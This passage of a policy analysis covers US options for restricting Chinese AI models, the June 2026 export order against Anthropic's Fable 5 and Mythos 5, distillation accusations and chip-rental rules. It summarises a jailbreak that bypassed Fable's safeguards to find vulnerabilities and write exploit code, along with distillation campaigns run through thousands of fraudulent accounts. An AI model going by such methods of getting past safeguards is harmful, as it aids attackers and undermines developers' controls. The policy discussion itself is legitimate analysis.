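The Entity List covers only exports to a listed company, and downloading the company's published weights sends it nothing. Press accounts often get this wrong. Hindustan Times, for example, suggests that American firms would need a licence to use a listed laboratory's models. Listing DeepSeek might deter cautious lawyers, but it would mainly affect DeepSeek's access to American technology. An interagency committee approved the listing in 2025, but Reuters reported in June 2026 that the administration had held it back, along with listings of more than 100 other companies, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

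Sanctions would go further. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. Blocking sanctions on Moonshot would bar American companies from paying it for access. They would also forbid the separate agreement that Moonshot's licence requires of large hosts, so the big American cloud companies could no longer lawfully sell Kimi K3. DeepSeek's MIT licence requires no such agreement, so sanctions on DeepSeek would not obviously stop American companies from hosting its weights.

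The supply-chain rules are the most direct existing tool. They let the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in technology from companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction if the risk is unacceptable. Commerce used them in 2024 to stop Kaspersky's American sales and updates, but it did not penalise customers who kept the software. The same rule would do much less to reduce existing use of a downloaded model, which keeps working as before, whereas an antivirus program soon loses most of its value without updates.

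These powers are also limited, because the emergency law behind them does not let the president restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books and films. Federal judges relied on that exception in 2020 to block the first attempt to ban TikTok. A lawyer for Hugging Face would surely argue that freely published model weights are informational materials too.

The constitutional objection is similar but broader. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to make a written request to the post office to receive communist propaganda from abroad. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. As a foreign company abroad, DeepSeek could not claim this protection, but American researchers and hosts could.

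Weights are harder to treat as speech than source code, because nobody reads 2.8 trillion numbers to learn what their author thinks, though researchers do study and exchange them. Even if weights counted as speech, a ban could survive. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted what the program did. Under that reasoning, a ban on weights that help people build weapons would be more likely to survive than a ban on weights that repeat Beijing's view of Taiwan.

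The government's best precedent is the TikTok case of January 2025, in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell it or leave the American market. The justices relied mainly on concerns about the data TikTok could collect from its 170 million American users. The same argument would support a law against DeepSeek's app, but it would give little support to a ban on self-hosting the company's models, since self-hosting by itself sends DeepSeek no data.

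### China's licensing regime

China already keeps most foreign chatbots out without formally prohibiting them. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the answers had to be acceptable. The service also had to refuse at least 95 percent of a separate list of forbidden questions. If a foreign service does not comply, the regulator can have other agencies block it.

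On paper, any company could meet this condition of entry. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, but two years later Beijing had still approved no American model. American developers are partly responsible because they refuse Chinese customers. In February 2025, Alibaba's chairman confirmed that Apple had chosen Alibaba as a partner to provide AI features on the iPhones it sells in China.

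China controls information tightly, but its rules exempt companies and researchers that use a model without offering it to the public. Chinese developers could therefore download Meta's Llama and learn from it, and the start-up 01.AI based an early model on Llama's design. An American ban on self-hosting would be stricter than China's rules in this respect.

The exclusion hurt Chinese users most at the start. Baidu opened its chatbot to the general public only in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT appeared. The exclusion hurts users less now that domestic models come close to the frontier. Supporters of an American ban could cite this progress as a sign that a protected market produces its own substitutes, but it is hard to know how much the protection contributed, because China's developers also had a large pool of engineers, state support and foreign research to build on.

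### The case for a ban, premise by premise

A case for prohibiting private use of Chinese models needs four premises:

1. The models do harm that users' own precautions do not prevent.
2. A ban would substantially reduce their use.
3. Users could switch to good enough substitutes.
4. The side effects would be smaller than the harm avoided.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, compares foreign models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress heard a warning about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Removing it later took years and cost billions of dollars.

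AI models spread much as telecom equipment does, but they are often easier to remove. A carrier has to send people up thousands of masts to replace its equipment, while a company that buys model access can often switch by changing a few settings and testing the results. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic to a Chinese model in 2026, according to Straight Arrow News' *China weighs pulling AI models as US reliance comes into focus*, and it could presumably move back. Switching would be harder for companies that have trained their own product on Chinese weights, as Cursor's maker did with Composer 2, because they would need to repeat that training on another model.

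Companies also say they take precautions. Airbnb told Reuters that it uses only a few Chinese models, all through approved American providers. According to Uren, DoorDash told the House committees that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, accepts only secure file formats and checks that files have not changed. Thomson Reuters, which owns the news agency, runs a substantially retrained Qwen on its own systems. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, says risks remain even with such precautions. He is right about slant and possible backdoors. But justifying a prohibition requires a rough estimate of the remaining harm, and nobody has published one. So the first premise is well supported for DeepSeek's app but mostly conjecture for careful self-hosting.

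The second premise depends on who uses the models and how. Chinese models made up 4.5 percent of American companies' model use on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025, according to CNBC figures cited by Straight Arrow News. Since 8 February 2026 their weekly share has stayed above 30 percent, peaking at 46 percent. By July the five most used models on the platform were Chinese, according to Exame's *O caminho que Trump pode seguir para tirar a IA chinesa* (2026).

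The Chinese share of the whole American market could be well below 30 percent. Besides self-hosting, OpenRouter's data leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Its customers also compare prices between models, so they are more likely than most to pick a cheap one. Airbnb says its AI runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models".

A ban would probably stop most of the use that OpenRouter records. Marketplaces and cloud companies are few, large and easy to inspect, and listed companies would obey. But when an American cloud company hosts the model, the data already stays with an American firm, so the ban would work best against a fairly low-risk kind of use. App stores are just as easy to police, and the data risk there is much greater. Self-hosting is the hardest to detect, because a small company that downloaded Qwen last year leaves no record with anyone the government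 could ask.

Price is the obvious problem for the third premise. Straight Arrow News cites a Citi estimate that Chinese models cost 18 cents per million tokens on average, against 4 dollars for comparable American ones. At those prices, a start-up that uses 10 billion tokens a month would pay 40,000 dollars a month instead of 1,800. That may overstate the increase, because the start-up could choose a cheap American model, and one of these sometimes cost less per task than DeepSeek V4 Pro in CAISI's tests. A large company could bear even the full increase if AI is a small part of the cost of its product.

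Companies that need to modify the model they use have fewer alternatives. Airbnb told the House committees that closed models gave it "limited flexibility", while open-weight ones gave it full flexibility. American open-weight models include Nvidia's Nemotron, Meta's Muse Glimmer and Reflection AI's Beam. But the committees found none that competes on both price and performance, and they put building an American alternative first among their recommendations. That is the right order, since a ban would do much less harm once such a model exists.

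The fourth premise concerns a ban's other effects, and the main domestic worry is competition. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote in July that the leading closed-model companies already dominate revenue and want the government to remove their open competitors. Sacks has long opposed heavy regulation, but a ban would leave many customers with fewer suppliers, and two of the remaining suppliers lobbied for restrictions. A ban could also weaken security because, as The Decoder notes, defenders use open models too.

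The Chinese embassy told Reuters that politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances", and that China would protect its companies' rights. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes experts who call the proposed restrictions a sign of American anxiety and predict that they would not halt China's progress. Their prediction is plausible, since Chinese developers earn little from Americans who download their weights for free. But China's complaint about market access is hard to take at face value when its own regulator has approved no American chatbot. Officials in Washington evidently take the risk of retaliation seriously, since they have held back DeepSeek's listing for so long.

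The case for a ban is strongest for the developer's own app. The app sends data to China, stores can remove it, and users who want the same model can find it on an American host. The case is weaker for self-hosted weights, because the harm is uncertain, enforcement is weak and the substitutes are poor.

By late November 2026, the US government had not banned private use in either form. CTB with Zhou Zhou found in October that it had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. In November, Reuters reported, via AsiaOne, that officials were considering mandatory disclosure instead, partly because new restrictions could anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. If adopted, it would give the government its first reliable count of the private use missing from OpenRouter's data.

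## Withholding a country's own models from foreigners

In June 2026 the US government stopped foreigners from using two American models, though it has not banned Americans from using Chinese ones. It relied on export law, which Congress wrote mainly for goods, blueprints and software. A model sold through an API stays on servers its developer controls, so lawyers disagreed about whether letting a foreigner use it counts as an export.

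### What could count as an export

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain items abroad. With an AI model, the "item" could be any of four things.

| What the foreigner receives | Example | Whom a control would affect |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | A company copies a closed model to a data centre in Ireland | Hosts and partners abroad |
| Controlled technology, while in the United States (a "deemed export") | An Indian engineer in San Francisco works on the weights | Foreign employees |
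| A dangerous output | A user in Brazil gets working attack code from a model | People who ask for such things |
| Remote access | A translator in Kenya uses the model through an app | Every foreign user |

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's home country. US permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals.

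The United States first tried to control model weights through the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule dealt mostly with chips, but it also put closed model weights on the export control list under a new entry, 4E091 (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025). The entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but not published weights. Developers don't sell copies of their best closed models, so the control mainly concerned data centres abroad that might host or train them. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* describes a related presumption that some rentals of computing power to Chinese developers would end in an illegal export of a controlled model.

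Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule, and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told his officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The rule was formally rescinded only in November 2026, as part of a new rule on chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). For the eighteen months in between, the control on weights remained law but was not enforced.

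### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

That Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national anywhere in the world access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

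The letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. BIS had often used such letters to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security notes. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Kessler later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

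Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. It could see roughly where a user was connecting from, but not whether someone in Chicago was Canadian or American. Business customers made this harder, because when a company's software sends a request to Fable automatically, the request doesn't show which employee triggered it or that person's nationality. Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, then its best public model after Fable.

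The dispute was about a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found in Fable. It bypassed the model's safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said this made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It added that by this standard no developer could release a new frontier model, since every safeguard in the industry has similar gaps.

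Anthropic later repeated the Amazon work on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit code, even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but most of the models it named were on public sale, so anyone with the Amazon report could check it. The government published no evidence of its own.

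If Anthropic's tests are right, this jailbreak gave foreign attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. The government may have worried more broadly that a bypass found within three days of release meant worse ones would follow. That would be a reason for caution with any strong model, but *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

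Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI had received no public order, but it limited the release at the government's request and described the limit as a short-term step.

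On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary coding. It also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The German broadcaster DW reported that Lutnick's letter lifting the controls cited commitments of this kind. The controls therefore got the government more access to Anthropic's models, whether or not they hindered foreign attackers.

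### Why remote use fits export law badly

Rozenshtein, a law professor, wrote about the order three days after it was issued, before its text was public. He found the legal authority for it plausible, but only for some of what it might cover.

He thinks a control on weights fits best, because the weights are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have let every customer keep using the model. It would also have stopped Anthropic's foreign engineers from working on the model, possibly including people the company needed to repair the safeguards.

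The legal case for controlling outputs is weaker. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as certain software for cyberattacks, so instructions for building such software might qualify. That could justify blocking those answers. To justify blocking a foreigner's request to translate a letter, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably tell such requests from dangerous ones, which the two sides disputed.

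Controls on remote access have the weakest legal support. BIS said in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions since, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Export-control experts who spoke to Reuters objected to the order on the same grounds.

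Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, did little to help the government's case. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter restricts the two models by name and does not mention dangerous outputs. So Commerce would have to argue that letting someone use Fable "releases" the model to them. But BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology. A Fable user sees answers, which do not reveal the model's weights, design or code.

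Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, so access amounts to release. Anthropic has warned for months that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard essay answers with an analogy from software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but excludes object code, the version a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to source code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of copying a model should not make access to the model a release either. The analogy is good and, if anything, generous to Commerce, since questioning a model does not recover its original weights.

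The letter cites two legal grounds. The first allows controls on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied it to every country, which Mayer Brown says has no precedent. The second allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It suits a worldwide order better because it is not tied to particular countries, but it still leaves open whether remote use is an export. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down.

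Sanctions law covers services more easily, and the Treasury already bars American companies from providing some cloud services to Russia. But sanctions law also exempts informational materials, an exception that helped defeat the first TikTok ban, and a model's answers look much like such materials.

Congress could settle the matter with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licences for remote access as well as for exports. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The main aim was to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries, but the text covers more than that. In June, Lawler tried to attach the act to a larger bill through *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which defines remote access as a foreign person's access, through a network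 connection, to any item under American export jurisdiction.

The Senate had not passed the Act by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. If it has not passed by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again with a new bill. BIS had asked for the Act, so it is harder for Commerce to claim that it already had the power in June. Even with the Act, Commerce would have to show that a model is a controlled item, and it has rescinded the only entry on the control list written for model weights.

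### Developers' own bars on Chinese customers

American developers were refusing Chinese customers long before the June order. OpenAI has never officially offered ChatGPT in mainland China, and in July 2024 it began blocking API traffic from there. Anthropic does not serve China either. In September 2025 it extended its ban to any company more than half owned by firms based in countries it does not serve, wherever the company operates. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary, for example, cannot buy access to Claude under Anthropic's terms. An Anthropic executive said at the time that the change would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

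These rules are easier to apply than the June order because they rely on facts a seller can usually find out. An internet address gives a location, a payment card has a country, and company registers often show who owns a business. A determined customer can disguise all of these facts by connecting through a proxy abroad and paying with a foreign card.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude by generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. Each account may have looked ordinary, so Anthropic had to find patterns across thousands of them.

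### What distillation transfers

Anthropic says the three companies wanted Claude's answers for distillation. The basic method is simple. A developer sends a question *x* to the stronger model and gets back an answer made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. It then adjusts its own model's weights, θ, to make that answer more likely, by reducing the quantity

**L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)**

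Here p_θ is the probability the weaker model gives to each token of the answer, given the question and the tokens before it. A token with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the total, but only 0.7 if training raises its probability to 0.5. This is ordinary language-model training, except that another model wrote the text.

The weaker model picks up the stronger one's behaviour on the kinds of questions the developer asked, such as how to break down a coding task or when to use a tool. The developer does not get the stronger model's weights or training data, and learns little about how to build such a model from scratch. The developer gains less from answers alone than from answers with the reasoning behind them. American developers therefore hide most of their models' reasoning, and rivals have an incentive to try to extract it.

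DeepSeek reported that distillation brought a smaller model close to R1's score in a mathematics competition. A mid-sized Qwen model trained on R1's answers and reasoning solved 72.6 percent of the problems, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained a Qwen model of the same size by trial and error, it solved 47.0 percent.

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples for this, and Anthropic's count for Moonshot alone is more than four times as high. But the comparison probably overstates what Moonshot could have gained. DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning and was training a much weaker model, which had more to learn from R1 than a model already close to its teacher would.

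Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and developers routinely use it to make small versions of their own models. Fortune raises the question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic's stated complaint is that the Chinese companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. That complaint is clearer than the charge of theft, which would depend on whether a customer steals anything by training on answers it has paid for.

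### The accusations of 2026

TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that Moonshot's campaign produced more than 3.4 million exchanges and MiniMax's more than 13 million. Those two nearly account for the total, so DeepSeek's part must have been small. Anthropic identified Moonshot partly from request details that matched the public profiles of its senior staff. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

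In April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about such attempts. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot in July of distilling Fable and said the company had built an internal platform that could switch quickly between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection.

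In September, Anthropic said it had disrupted distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. The same month, OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to the American broadcaster VOA.

Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from distillation and told Chinese media that they came from changes to the model's architecture. Beijing has called such accusations by American companies groundless. Researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, say the American claims lack evidence, and some credit K3's technical innovations.

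The public evidence that K3 learned from Claude is suggestive. Soon after the launch, a screenshot circulated in which K3 introduced itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, analysed K3's answers statistically and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. Training on Claude's answers would explain this, as would training on the open internet, which is now full of text that Claude wrote, though a high rate is harder to explain that way. Neither explanation points to Fable in particular.

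The dates also limit what Fable could have contributed to K3. Fable was on public sale from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, about 18 days in all before Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July. A model of K3's size takes far longer than that to train, so Fable's answers could have affected only the last stage of the work. Older Claude models had been available for much longer, and Moonshot could have learned more from those.

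Nobody outside the companies appears to have published a numerical estimate of how much distillation helped K3, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that distillation matters mainly for post-training, the later rounds of training. Blocking it would therefore slow intermediate releases first. A new flagship needs a lot of computing power for pretraining, the long first stage, and answers from Claude cannot replace that computing power.

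### Does withholding deny capability?

The case for withholding is strongest for the weights of a closed model, because nobody can recall a copy once a foreign government has it. A state also loses little by refusing to share them, because developers already keep these weights to themselves. The Blaze's opinion article *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026) sensibly argues that the case for requiring a licence is stronger the more lasting capability a transaction transfers, and that ordinary use of a monitored service should normally be allowed.

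Cutting off all foreign users is much harder to justify. An attacker who lost Fable in June could still use GPT-5.5 or download Kimi K2.7. The most skilled attackers had more to lose, because no open-weight model could then match Mythos at hacking. A permanent cut-off might have kept that level of skill from them for four to seven months, based on AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag. But Fable's safeguards were already supposed to block those skills, so the order added protection only where the safeguards failed. The order also took Mythos away from the partners who used it for defence.

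Restricting Mythos to vetted partners, as Anthropic did from the start, gets most of this benefit and sacrifices much less, because it withholds the abilities that other models lack and leaves the ordinary ones on sale. Foreign defenders who are not vetted go without those abilities, and a delay of a few months is useful only if the vetted partners spend it repairing software.

Rival laboratories want training material more than they want to use the model, so withholding access from them has a different purpose. Judging by the 24,000 accounts, these restrictions often fail, but they still force a laboratory to keep buying new accounts and risk losing access in the middle of a project. They also give the developer a clear reason to close an account without having to prove what the customer did with the answers. If Chan is right, the restrictions slow Chinese developers somewhat between major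 releases. They probably have little effect on who can build the next large model.

Barring foreign customers is certain to lose revenue, and some of that revenue goes to competitors. If a Singapore company cannot buy Claude because its owner is Chinese, it can run Kimi or Qwen instead, and a Chinese developer gains a customer. Anthropic could afford to lose a few hundred million dollars. Losing every foreign customer would cost far more, because sales abroad help pay for the next model. Even a short cut-off makes foreign buyers wary.

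A developer can see what its customers do, but not after they switch to another model. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations, including cyberattacks, surveillance and fraud, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company says it shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. If the same people had run Kimi K3 on their own machines, no company would have been watching. This is a reason to keep selling ordinary models to ordinary foreigners, because the few who turn out to be criminals can find a substitute that nobody monitors. It hardly justifies selling Mythos to a hostile intelligence service, which would do its damage before anyone closed the account.

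## Withholding chips and rented computing power

Moonshot switched to training on answers from Google's and Meta's models when answers from Claude and OpenAI's models became harder to collect, according to an unnamed source in a Reuters report, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Computing power is harder to replace because American companies, above all Nvidia, design the leading AI chips. Since 2022, the US government has tried to slow the development of Chinese models by keeping those chips from Chinese developers.

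### From selling chips to renting them out

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. In 2023 it closed a loophole for large numbers of smaller chips and extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) reports that the requirement for subsidiaries still applies. In April 2025 the US government also banned sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for that market, but it allowed them again that summer. In January 2026 BIS began considering sales of Nvidia's much stronger H200 case by case. BIS's *Revision to License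 Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps shipments to China at half the number shipped to American customers. By the end of May, the government had approved sales of 879,000 of the 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips requested, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Very few had reached China by July, and in November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them.

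These rules stopped a Chinese company from buying H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia, but not from renting time on H100s in someone else's. BIS's older advisory opinions treated rented computing power, like online software, as not covered by export law, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips.

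BIS released a rule to close the gap on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an "interim final" rule, which means that it applies while the public can still comment on it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and other legal summaries describe how it works:

1. A seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 330 of Nvidia's B200 chips. The same rule applies to companies from Macau and other places under American arms embargoes.
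2. Data centres that share a workload count as one. Renting through an intermediary counts too, and so does training a model on a Chinese company's behalf, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).
3. The seller must find out how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.
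4. A data centre that takes on such customers later needs its own licence. The seller has to warn it of this in advance.
5. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil need a licence even if no Chinese company will use them. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the required monthly reports reach BIS.
6. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS issued guidance on 1 December that gives the deadline as 17 February 2027, according to VOA.

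BIS will decide applications case by case. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or social media posts, unless they include generative models, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

The legal basis for restricting chip shipments is firmer than for restricting rentals. Shipping a chip to Malaysia is an ordinary export, but when a Malaysian data centre rents out chips it already owns, only data crosses a border. According to WilmerHale, BIS appears to be claiming new authority over the rental service itself. BIS also maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited rentals when a Chinese company was a data centre's main user, so operators that relied on the older opinions could be liable for past contracts.

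### What the limit means for a training run

BIS measures chips by "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is about 15,800. The limit is a combined score of 12 million, which takes 758 H100s or 334 B200s to exceed. This is why Reuters gives the limit as 750 chips and VOA gives it as 330.

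The time a training run takes is

**t = C / (N × r)**

where *C* is the number of operations in the run, *N* is the number of chips and *r* is the number of useful operations each chip performs in a second. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 757 H100s at one site, the most that stays within the limit. Assume that each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (about 40 percent of its peak), that none ever fails, and that they all work on one run without a break.

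| Training run | Size | Time on 757 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, the basis of R1 | About 2.8 million chip-hours, as DeepSeek reported | 5 months |
| The largest Chinese runs, by Epoch AI's estimate | 2 × 10²⁵ operations | 2.1 years |
| A run five times larger | 10²⁶ operations | 10.5 years |

The first row also assumes that an H100 is as fast as the H800 chips DeepSeek used. The H800 was an export version of the H100 with slower connections between chips.

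Two years is too long for a flagship model, because competitors would have overtaken it before training ended. Using 8-bit arithmetic throughout would at best halve the time. To finish in 90 days at the assumed speed, the developer would need about 6,400 H100s, more than eight times the limit. It could rent 750 chips in each of nine countries but could not combine them for one run, because data centres that share a workload count as one.

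The limit mainly affects the largest new models, because smaller jobs remain possible. Kimi K3's weights fill about twenty H100s, so 757 chips could hold at most 37 copies of the model to answer customers' questions. A Chinese developer could also train a model like DeepSeek V3.

Slowing the development of Chinese models is worthwhile if a shortage of computing power is holding Chinese developers back, if the United States can close the workarounds, if somebody makes good use of the extra time, and if China's chipmakers gain less from the restrictions than its model developers lose.

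### Is computing power the bottleneck?

The most specific evidence comes from two November 2026 news reports, one by Reuters and one by the Wall Street Journal that appeared in Hindustan Times. Nearly all of this evidence relies on unnamed sources.

| Model | Reported effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's GLM-5.5 | Missed its planned November release | Two unnamed people |
| | Could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later | One of them |
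| Moonshot's major releases | Interval could grow from 6 months to 12 or more without any overseas computing power | One unnamed person |
| Moonshot's Kimi K4 | Could come out around the middle of 2027 | The same person's estimate |
| DeepSeek's V5 | No delay reported; in training on Huawei chips | Unnamed people |

The missed November date is poor evidence that the new rule works. Z.ai was already behind schedule when the rule took effect, and existing data centres had until February to get licences. One source blamed part of the delay on American safeguards against distillation. The rule might cause a further delay, but so far that is only a forecast.

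Moonshot's case fits the arithmetic better. It rents the computing power it trains on, mostly prefers overseas providers, and could not replace the lost capacity with Chinese data centres, according to the source. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so K4 would normally be due around January 2027. A mid-2027 release would be five or six months late. That forecast assumes Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power, but the rule still permits smaller rentals and licensed ones.

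Customers can see some signs of the shortage. Since mid-November DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read. Moonshot apologised in October for restricting use of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Journal that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because they lacked computing capacity.

In 2025 China's chip shortage most affected the running of finished models, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. The article also suggests that the shortage is one reason Chinese developers publish their weights, because a foreign company with plenty of chips can then serve the customers that the developer cannot. Chip controls may therefore have both delayed Chinese models and helped them spread.

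The best counterevidence is that Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier. CAISI and AISI estimate that, after nearly four years of controls, the leading Chinese models are roughly four to eight months behind. More efficient designs are part of the reason. Z.ai says its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4, released in late November, matches models with two to three trillion parameters, though no independent group seems to have confirmed this.

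However, efficiency doesn't remove the disadvantage, because Chinese developers publish many of their methods, and an American competitor with ten times as many chips can use them too. With efficient methods, a developer needs less computing power to reach a level others have already reached, but the methods give a developer with fewer chips no lasting advantage at the frontier.

Kyle Chan of Brookings expects limits on rented computing power to have a major impact on the long pretraining runs behind flagship models. He also expects Chinese models to fall further behind leading American ones in the near term. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that the effect will vary by developer. Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while others combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. Both forecasts are informed judgements rather than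 measurements, but together with Moonshot's account they make a good case that computing power limits the next generation of models.

### Rentals, smuggling and licensed sales

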